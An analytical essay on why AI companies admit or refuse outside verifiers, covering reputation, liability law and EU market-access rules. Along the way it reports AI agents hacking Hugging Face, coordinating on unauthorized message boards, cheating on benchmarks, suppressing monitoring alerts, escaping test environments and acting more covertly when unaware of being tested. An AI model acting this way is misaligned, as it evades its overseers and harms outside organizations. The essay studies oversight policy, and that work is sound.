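A company that can block a bad report risks little by inviting a verifier, so the invitation is only weak evidence that the company expects a good one. Contract excerpts show that OpenAI requires testers to get written approval before publishing research from their work for the company. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran independently on a released model. It kept the final say over what went into its system cards, the reports it publishes alongside new models. A favorable summary in a system card is weaker evidence if the verifier could not have published an unfavorable one.

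A company can reduce this problem by announcing in advance who the verifiers are, what they will examine and when they will report. People will then notice if the report never appears. METR's Frontier Risk Report lacked this protection, because a company could drop out without public notice. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, disclosed even less. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it intended to share its model with independent organizations but preferred not to name them. Unnamed testers may help a company find faults, but they do little for its reputation, because outsiders can't judge how competent or independent they are.

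### Who notices a refusal

The AI Safety Index offers some evidence on whether audiences notice when companies keep quiet. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and a panel of seven outside experts graded the companies. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey, which covers outside testing, whistleblowing policies and internal use of AI. The latest survey also covers evaluators' financial and governance ties to the company and any commercial dependence on it.

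Five of the nine companies answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and neither did xAI, for the first time since the first edition. The previous edition, which covered eight companies, also drew five responses, which the institute called "a win for transparency" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

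xAI fell from fourth to seventh place and from a D to an F. This looks like a penalty for silence, but the panel had weightier complaints. Reviewers criticized xAI for the reported mass generation of sexual images of children with its Grok model, for "gaping holes" in its risk assessment and for showing no evidence of a meaningful safety team. In 2025 xAI had also told the institute that it commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud give a better idea of how much the survey itself counts. Z.ai answered and scored 0.88 out of a possible 4.3, while Alibaba Cloud didn't answer and scored 0.87. The companies differ in other ways, but if silence carried a large penalty, one would expect a wider gap.

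The Index is also an imperfect measure of access. The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on what companies publish and acknowledges that it must assume their official reports are truthful. A company can therefore earn a good grade with detailed documents that no outsider has checked. Anthropic came first overall even though the panel noted "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", a harsh description given that METR had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report the year before.

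The institute ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly because it worked with a wide range of outside testers, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind received the same C+ in that area. OpenAI's overall grade still fell from C+ to C. This edition covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, before the Hugging Face breach and before any company had announced embedded evaluators, so companies could get more credit for access in a later edition.

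The grades reached a wider audience. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the companies' weakened commitments and listed the failing grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told readers in the technology business that the results raised questions about vendor governance, but cautioned that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. But readers who see only an overall grade can't tell whether a company turned verifiers away or did badly on something else.

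People seem to notice more quickly when a company gives less than it promised. Within a day of OpenAI's November announcement, many AI researchers had pointed out that the program fell short of Altman's pledge, according to Mother Jones. A company that promises nothing avoids this criticism, so a cautious executive might promise less.

### Who rewards openness

So far there seems to be no good public evidence that customers, recruits or investors reward an AI company for admitting verifiers. The eWeek article suggests that business customers might care about safety grades, but not that any changed suppliers. None of the Index's 37 indicators measures sales, hiring or investment.

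Researchers could in principle gather better evidence. Large customers could report whether they ask for outside assessments before signing a contract, and how often the answer changes their choice. Companies could ask recruits why they accepted or refused an offer. For listed companies such as Google and Meta, a researcher could check how the share price moved when they announced access, though the effect would be hard to detect because AI evaluations are such a small part of their business. In each case, the researcher would also have to separate the effect of access from the effects of everything else that makes a company look responsible, such as published safety research or a cautious chief executive.

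Altman promised embedded evaluators in response to Anthropic's pledge, as Mowshowitz recounts. This resembles a small case of unravelling, because once one leading company had offered deep access, silence from its closest rival would have looked worse. Altman evidently thought some audience would care, though he may have been thinking of lawmakers more than customers. OpenAI could also get much of the immediate benefit from the announcement alone.

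### After the Hugging Face breach

An incident can make a company's silence much less ambiguous. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The following week, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. After that, nobody could take silence from OpenAI to mean that it had nothing to report. On July 29 it announced that METR and Redwood would assess the models' behavior and publish their terms, scope and findings. OpenAI had already been working with the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the attack, but did not announce a public report from CrowdStrike.

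This timing suggests that the breach made outside review more valuable to OpenAI. The invitation was also easy to make, because researchers from METR and Redwood were already testing OpenAI's monitoring system that month. Besides gaining credibility, OpenAI used the researchers' work in its own technical report.

OpenAI set terms that limited how much trust the review could restore. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that six of the seven agreed questions closely matched ones METR had already proposed for investigating such incidents. OpenAI added the other, which asked whether ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark the agents were working on, had contributed to their misbehavior. The researchers found that it had. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the agents could not have broken into roughly 30 to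 40 percent of the target programs in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. The question was fair, but the answer shifted some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the benchmark.

The researchers did not examine whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced it or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI again would especially want to know these things. OpenAI also limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers read dated from July 7 or later. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13, but the investigation's scope excluded both. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had "dictated the terms".

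OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report apart from a general description of its scope and terms. It let the researchers quote 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company contained more than 100. They paraphrased some of the others. They stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had made no other redactions important to their conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

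Even on these terms, the public learned a good deal from the review. On August 26 METR and Redwood published 91 pages and OpenAI published 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had initially said the models broke in to obtain test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked. They also found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. A company trying only to protect its image would have had little reason to publicize these findings. OpenAI also supplied fuller records for the last visit, which raised the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300.

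The researchers said they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident. They wrote that this concern affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. They also adjusted the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Readers therefore have more reason to rely on the report's counts and direct observations than on how alarming or reassuring it sounds.

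The review did not satisfy OpenAI's critics. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then "taking full credit" for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. In Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic described OpenAI's investigation and the changes it announced as the least the company could do. In November, Mother Jones still cited the six days on site as a reason for doubt. These critics follow AI closely, so their reactions don't show whether customers or the wider public trusted OpenAI more after the review. The critics might have been harsher still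 if OpenAI had investigated alone.

METR has since begun investigating incidents at Anthropic in which Claude models got out of test environments and into outside organizations' systems, as Tom's Guide reported in October. Two companies have now brought in the same verifier after their agents broke into other organizations' systems. In both cases the public already knew about the incident, so it is unclear whether either company would have brought in METR if it could have kept the incident quiet.

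## Protection from liability

A company may keep a fault quiet because it is worried about lawsuits as well as its reputation. If its AI system harms someone, the company can use an outside review in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. But if the verifier had already found the fault that caused the harm, its report shows that the company knew about the danger.

### Negligence, discovery and privilege

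Someone who sues a company over accidental harm usually has to prove negligence, which means that the company failed to take the care a reasonable company would have taken and that this failure caused the harm. Courts look at what comparable companies do, but they can also decide that a whole industry was careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply them. Passing a respected review would therefore help an AI company's defense but wouldn't guarantee that it wins.

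A company is generally responsible for dangers it should have known about, as well as those it did know about. Refusing a review therefore doesn't reliably protect it from blame, and refusal becomes harder to defend as more developers let verifiers in. But without a verifier's report, a claimant has to argue about what the company should have known, whereas a report that a safeguard failed is direct evidence of what it did know. California courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation if a company consciously disregarded other people's safety, and an ignored warning could help a claimant prove that it did.

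Claimants can get such a report through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents the other requests. They can also demand documents from the verifier. Confidentiality agreements and redactions in the public version don't normally prevent this, although a judge can limit who sees trade secrets.

The main exception is legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. A related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Companies sometimes have their lawyers hire a technical expert, hoping that the expert's report will be protected too, but this can fail. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it, because the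 bank would have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with dozens of employees, its accountant and four regulators.

Legal privilege fits poorly with outside verification because it depends on secrecy, and a verifier is supposed to report findings to outsiders. A company that shows a privileged document to an evaluator may lose the privilege, which helps explain why Anthropic keeps such documents from METR's team.

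### When a review pays

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company without outside review has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, for which it would pay damages of 100. A review leads it to fix some faults, which lowers the chance to 3%. But if harm still occurs, the damages double because the fault was already on record. A liability shield is a legal rule that reduces or bars claims against a company that has met a condition, such as passing an audit. In this example, the shield only stops the damages from doubling.

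| Situation | Chance of harm | Damages | Expected cost to the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Review without a shield | 3% | 200 | 6 |
| Review with a shield | 3% | 100 | 3 |

Without the shield, the review makes the public safer but raises the company's legal costs, so a company that counts only those costs refuses it. With the shield, the company saves 2 and accepts any review that costs less than 2.

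The shield is decisive in this example only because of the numbers chosen. Without a shield, the review would save the company money if the record raised damages by less than two-thirds, since 3% of 166 is just under 5. It would also save money if it cut the chance of harm to 2%, since 2% of 200 is 4. A company therefore has less need of a shield when it can fix what the verifier finds. It has most to fear from a report of faults that nobody yet knows how to fix, and frontier AI has many such faults.

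### From immunity to evidence in California

California's SB 813 originally offered much stronger protection than the law in the example. The March 2025 version of the bill, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have let private organizations chosen by the state's attorney general certify AI models and applications. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the certificate would have been an affirmative defense, which can defeat a claim even when the claimant has proved negligence. The defense excluded only intentional misconduct.

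The defense also covered businesses that used a certified system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity" and gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but still puts the cars on the road. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from that company or the developer.

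McNerney then agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified system had been careful unless the claimant produced evidence that it had not. The version of May 1, 2025 still included this presumption, according to California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By January 2026, the description of the bill in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included it. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the new framework "lacks clear incentives".

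TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill even when it offered near-total immunity. They objected to vague terms and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying organizations. This suggests that immunity alone may not win companies' support if they distrust the people who set the standards. But both groups represent many kinds of business, and a frontier developer that expects very large claims might value immunity more.

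Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives companies no immunity, no presumption of care, no limit on damages and no privilege for audit reports. Under the evidence rule that remains, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a suit over harm from an AI system.

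This clause probably adds little to what companies could already do. The Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of lawyers who represent injured people, argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed meaningful standards. The clause should spare a company an argument over whether its audit is relevant. But it doesn't keep the audit's contents out of court, so a claimant could still request the report and use it to prove what the company knew. In the invented example, the damages could still double.

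SB 813 also states that it creates no liability solely for failing to meet one of its standards. That protects a company from a new kind of claim, but a claimant could presumably still cite the failure as evidence of negligence. The law doesn't require audits. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for the independent verification organizations it will designate. If a company invites a verifier before then, there may be no standard to bring the review under the clause.

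### The auditor registry

AB 1405, which became law on the same day, may increase the legal risk of an audit. It covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, only auditors on a state registry may conduct them. According to the text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give the company a report with the results and supporting documentation. Where appropriate, the report must also describe measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. The auditor must keep both the report and the documentation for at least ten years.

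These rules are a sensible way to make audits useful, but they also produce a document a claimant would want, because it sets out what was wrong and what the company could have done about it. If the company made the recommended changes, the same document helps its defense. AB 1405 contains no liability shield and no privilege for the report. An earlier version would have restricted auditors' disclosure of confidential information, but the enacted text leaves this to contracts and professional rules.

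Reviews like METR's and Apollo's may fall outside both laws, because an investigation of whether a model deceives its developers isn't necessarily an audit of the controls needed to comply with state law. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had little or no statutory protection when they agreed to embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026, so such protection can't be essential for getting access. Fear of lawsuits could still have influenced the terms. OpenAI's restriction on what Apollo may publish from conversations with employees would keep damaging remarks out of a public report. But it would also prevent simple errors, and there is no public evidence that lawyers asked for it.

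### Shields and weak audits

Supporters of shields argue that companies should not be penalized for looking for faults. A company that never invites a verifier has fewer documents that could hurt it in court than one that does, and a shield can remove this advantage. A shield can also let a developer know in advance what standard of care a court will apply, rather than wait years for a jury to decide. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, described the bill as combining legal protection with business incentives. Fathom also hoped to become one of the certifying organizations, so it stood to benefit if companies needed certificates.

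The main objection is that a shield also protects a company that has passed a weak audit. If the company in the example had complete immunity, it would expect to pay nothing once certified, whether the audit had cut the chance of harm to 3% or left it at 5%. Injured people would bear the losses, and the company would have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest and least demanding certifier. The California Senate Judiciary Committee feared a "race to the bottom" as certifiers competed for clients. It also warned that businesses using certified systems would avoid looking for dangers, since ignorance would make it harder to show that they had caused harm intentionally.

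One reply is that the state can supervise the certifiers. SB 813's first draft let the attorney general revoke a certifier's status, but it relied on certifiers to audit their own independence. The enacted law requires the agency to consider whether verifiers manage conflicts of interest, and it bans payment that depends on the result. Another safeguard is to hold auditors accountable for their mistakes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter about AB 1405 in which four trade associations wanted auditors to face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. An insurer that must pay the damages also has a reason to want strict inspections, as in the nuclear industry.

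A rebuttable presumption answers part of the objection, because the claimant can try to show that the audit was poor. But the claimant needs to see the audit to do that, and a law that also made audit reports privileged would take away that evidence.

The best reply is to narrow the shield. Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith auditing and safety research that avoid a liability gap and apply only if auditors follow established best practices. The shield in the example is similarly narrow because the company still pays 100 for any harm, which gives it a reason to prevent harm. Even a narrow shield would be too generous to a company that read about a serious fault and ignored it. A legislature could prevent this by protecting only companies that promptly correct the faults auditors find.

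### What happened with environmental audits

US environmental law has used conditions like these since the Environmental Protection Agency adopted its audit policy in 1995. Under the policy, a company that finds a violation through an audit, reports it promptly and corrects it can escape the punitive part of a fine. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify. The policy also doesn't protect companies from lawsuits by people injured by the pollution.

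More than 20 states went further, beginning with Oregon in 1993. Some passed audit privilege laws, which let companies keep environmental audit reports confidential, usually with exceptions for fraud and for violations they fail to correct. Others passed audit immunity laws, which reduce or cancel penalties for violations that a company finds, reports and corrects. The federal agency opposed these laws and pressed several states, including Texas, to narrow them. It was especially concerned that privilege would hide evidence from regulators and the public.

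*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examined which facilities reported their own violations under the federal policy. Facilities were more likely to do so if they had recently faced enforcement measures or if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. This supports the argument that legal protection encourages companies to disclose faults, but it also suggests that protection works better when companies think a regulator might catch them anyway. It's less clear how much of the difference immunity laws caused, because the states that passed them may have differed from others in ways that also affected reporting.

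Companies may also choose to report the violations that matter least. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico found that the violations companies reported under the EPA's self-audit policy were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself. Many were failures to file reports or keep records. An AI company with similar protection might disclose gaps in its paperwork while avoiding a review of its most dangerous models.

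More self-reporting doesn't necessarily mean better compliance. Sarah Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (2005) examined compliance with hazardous waste rules. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?* (2011), which she wrote with Mary Evans and Lirong Liu, found that auditing had no significant long-run effect on Michigan manufacturers' compliance with those rules. Stafford's *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007) found that facilities that reported violations were less likely to be inspected later. Companies may value that reward even if their compliance doesn't improve.

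The programs in these studies mostly reduced government fines, so the studies provide weaker evidence for blocking lawsuits by injured people. They are also only loosely comparable to AI. A factory can check its waste against written rules, but few rules for frontier AI are that precise. Environmental agencies could also send inspectors to factories, whereas an AI company can usually refuse to let a verifier in.

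### California's suit against OpenAI

AI companies now face more enforcement. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that it misled the public and knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His office called the breach "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

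The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community, and of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

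Even SB 813's first draft might not have protected OpenAI here, because the defense it offered applied to claims for personal injury and property damage. A different suit, which Florida filed against OpenAI in June 2026, includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Under strict liability, a company can be liable even if it was careful, so a favorable review is less useful as a defense. OpenAI would also have trouble blaming its agents if someone they had harmed sued. AB 316, a California law from 2025, bars developers from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to CalMatters.

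Much of the evidence reported so far comes from OpenAI itself. Bonta points to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also cites a research report from a month later, in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

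OpenAI's disclosures helped the state build its case, but the state also objects that the company withheld records. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September. The complaint accuses the company of obstructing the inquiry and says it responded with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

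Outside reviews have so far appeared mainly in OpenAI's defense. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, cited the independent report on the breach as part of an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misbehaving models. Press accounts of the complaint don't mention any finding by METR or Redwood as evidence for the state. Because the two groups investigated after the breach, their report can't show that OpenAI was careful beforehand, but it could help the company argue that it responded responsibly and needs less court supervision.

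The state may yet try to use the reviewers' work against OpenAI. In its suit, the state accuses OpenAI of inadequate monitoring, so an obvious document to request in discovery would be the unpublished full version of METR and Redwood's report on OpenAI's monitoring system. If the state did so, other AI companies would have a concrete example of the legal risk of letting verifiers put their findings in writing.

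## Access to markets

Market access is the permission or practical ability to sell in a country, to a class of customer or to a government. It gives a company a reason to admit verifiers when a government or a large buyer refuses a product until an outsider has checked it. This pressure can come before anything has gone wrong, whereas liability mostly matters to a company afterward.

Market access differs from a good reputation because it requires a regulator's permission. A regulator can approve a company that the public distrusts or reject an admired one that skipped a required test. A company also needs permission again for its next model, whereas a single announcement can bring much of the reputational benefit.

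The condition also differs from compulsion because the company can leave the market. In July 2024, Meta said it would keep its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the European Union because the rules there were too uncertain. But for a company that stays, the condition works much like a legal duty.

Suppose a company earns 40 a year in a country. Outside checks would cost it 10 in staff time and delays, and a 5% chance of leaking a secret worth 200 to the company worldwide would add an expected loss of 10. The company would stay, because it earns more than the total cost of 20, but it would leave a country where it earned only 15. A country with a small market therefore can't demand as much access as one with a large market.

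The company could also sell without the checks and risk a penalty. If the penalty is 60 and the regulator catches one offender in five, skipping the checks has an expected cost of 12, which is less than the 20 the checks cost. The checks are cheaper only if the regulator catches more than one offender in three.

### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any other law to making outside checks a condition of selling frontier AI. It requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and reduce the "systemic risks" these pose. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that gives companies one way to comply. Most of its rules on outside evaluators are in one chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security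 Chapter*. The chapter's lead drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test it, in addition to running its own tests. The tests must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and any other systemic risk the company identifies. Evaluators should get "adequate" access, which can include the model's internal signals, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum for most tests.

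A company can skip the outside tests if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, such as one it has already assessed. The new model must not create a materially different danger, and any increase in its benchmark scores must be too small to matter for the risk. A model that advances the frontier should rarely qualify, but the company itself decides whether it does, at least at first.

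A company can also go ahead without outside tests if it searched early for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one, for instance after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The European think tank interface had proposed a similar exemption for companies that found no qualified evaluator after searching for four weeks, because outside evaluation was still a young field. It wanted this to be the only exemption.

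After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, its chain of thought and a version with fewer safeguards, with the same exception for similarly safe models. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay their publications by more than 30 business days. This publication right is much stronger than what testers had under the OpenAI contracts that required written approval. The Code gives this right for work on models already on the market, but its section on outside tests before release has no equivalent.

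Charnock and colleagues explain that the Code's standard of "appropriate" access can mean anything from current best practice to more innovative methods. Two companies could therefore offer very different access and both claim to comply.

Deeper access matters more as models get better at recognizing tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed passages from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 where it considered whether it was being tested. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An evaluator who can only send questions and read answers can't run this experiment and might conclude that the model is safer than it is. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from deeper access, but the experiment supports its argument.

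The Code's outside tests also depend on a company putting its model on the market, because the full assessment is due before that point. A company that keeps its most capable model for internal use may therefore not need to admit an evaluator at all, even though internal use can be dangerous, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

### Who signed and who refused

A company that doesn't sign the Code can still sell in Europe if it proves in another way that it complies with the Act. Signing is supposed to make this easier. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. OpenAI says it signed because it believes clear rules give companies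 "the certainty to keep building".

On August 1, 2025, Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies that don't build frontier models, so they probably have no obligations under the safety chapter. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai were not on the list.

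xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rules on outside evaluators. It called the Code's copyright provisions "an over-reach" and other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*. xAI therefore accepted the access rules on paper in the same year that it reported commissioning no such tests. A signature is weak evidence of what a company does.

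Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that it still hadn't signed at the end of July 2026. That same month, however, Reinisch (2026) announced in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Meta had agreed to sign a separate European code on labeling AI-generated content. Meta also took part in the Frontier Risk Report by METR, an outside evaluator, although the Code gave it no reason to do so.

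### What the Commission can do

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't punish violations for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

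A company that chooses to sell in Europe could be compelled to give access to verifiers it didn't choose. If the company's documents don't settle whether it complies with the Act, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can ask for access to the source code and fine a company that withholds access to the model. Under Article 93, it can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

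The Commission began with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to August 24, 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of questions covered safety, security and independent outside evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

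In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents, including how many there had been and how each company had changed its safety practices in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three research and advocacy groups then urged EU leaders to use other powers too, up to fines and removal from the market. The groups also objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. By late November the Commission had apparently neither fined a frontier developer nor carried out a compulsory evaluation.

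Political pressure could make the Commission more cautious. Soares reports that when it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". If companies expect that pressure to work, they will expect smaller penalties for ignoring the Code.

### Has the Code widened access?

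There is no clear public case of a company giving evaluators more access because of the Code. Some of what the Code lists was already happening. In 2025, for example, OpenAI described letting some outside testers use models without safeguards and read the models' chains of thought. The Code may have helped to keep such practices going.

Testing time is easier to compare. In answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in November 2025, OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access it gave an outside evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks. That is shorter than the Code's example of 20 business days, or four weeks.

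In May 2026 Apollo still described a "current voluntary access paradigm" and asked for EU guidelines on how much access evaluators should get. Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) said the company had strengthened its approach to safety in line with the EU framework. The post mentions outside experts and third-party evaluation, but no new access for evaluators.

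Some evaluators got longer access that autumn under new agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The more obvious causes are the Hugging Face breach, Amodei's public promise and the White House accord. The Code may also have played some part, since the Commission had asked companies about outside evaluations before these agreements were made.

Better evidence may come from the Code's requirements. Signatories have to publish criteria for choosing the evaluators who get free access after release, so researchers could check whether companies have published them and ask applicants what access they received. The AI Office is also developing a system to score evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organizations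 in July 2026. If the scores count in enforcement, a company will find it harder to satisfy the Code with a friendly or inexperienced evaluator.

### Business customers and insurers

Business customers already get AI companies to accept some outside checks. Many ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines how the supplier protects data. OpenAI and Anthropic have both obtained such reports. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an outside body had certified it under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. US federal agencies generally buy cloud services only after a security review under a program called FedRAMP, which usually involves an accredited outside assessor.

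These checks recur because customers want current reports. But they mostly cover the risks buyers worry about, such as data leaks. A bank that buys a chatbot has less reason to pay to test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Governments buy AI for more dangerous purposes, and Apollo wants the US to use standard evaluations when it buys frontier AI for high-stakes work.

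Insurers could make outside checks a condition of coverage, and at least one specialist does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several other insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. If a company can't buy coverage, insurance gives it no reason to allow an inspection.

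### Chemical makers and their inspectors

Chemical companies have dealt with market conditions and international inspectors for much longer. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans chemical weapons. It also lets inspectors visit private plants, because many weapons ingredients have peaceful uses too. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade group for large US producers, supported the treaty, and its members had been advising negotiators since the 1980s.

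Companies also tried out inspections while the treaty was still under negotiation. In 1989 the US government held a trial at an Akzo Chemicals plant in West Virginia, and other countries ran their own. A mock inspection team typically toured the plant and checked the plant's records against its declarations, while managers looked for secrets that a real inspection would expose. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Effects on the U.S. Chemical Industry* (1993) that inspections could reveal secrets such as a cheaper way to make a product, a small change in temperature at a key step or a list of customers. The trials let companies raise these problems while negotiators could still change the treaty.

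The negotiators' main answer was managed access, which lets a site cover or withhold unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. British officials had developed the idea in practice inspections of military sites. The treaty lists the methods in its rules for challenge inspections, which a member state can demand if it suspects another of cheating. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their traces, so that inspectors don't learn the recipe of an innocent product. It may also have inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. But a host that blocks inspectors' access must make every reasonable effort to resolve their concern another way.

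No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, so most experience comes from routine visits, which have a narrower purpose. At plants that handle chemicals on the second of the treaty's three lists, a visit lasts at most 96 hours. Inspectors check declared production against records and look for signs of banned chemicals. The site and the inspectors can agree beforehand on which areas and records the inspectors need, and an inspector can read a production log at the plant without taking a copy away. The US added its own protections. The Senate barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad, and a 1998 law lets companies seek compensation from the US government if an inspection costs them trade secrets.

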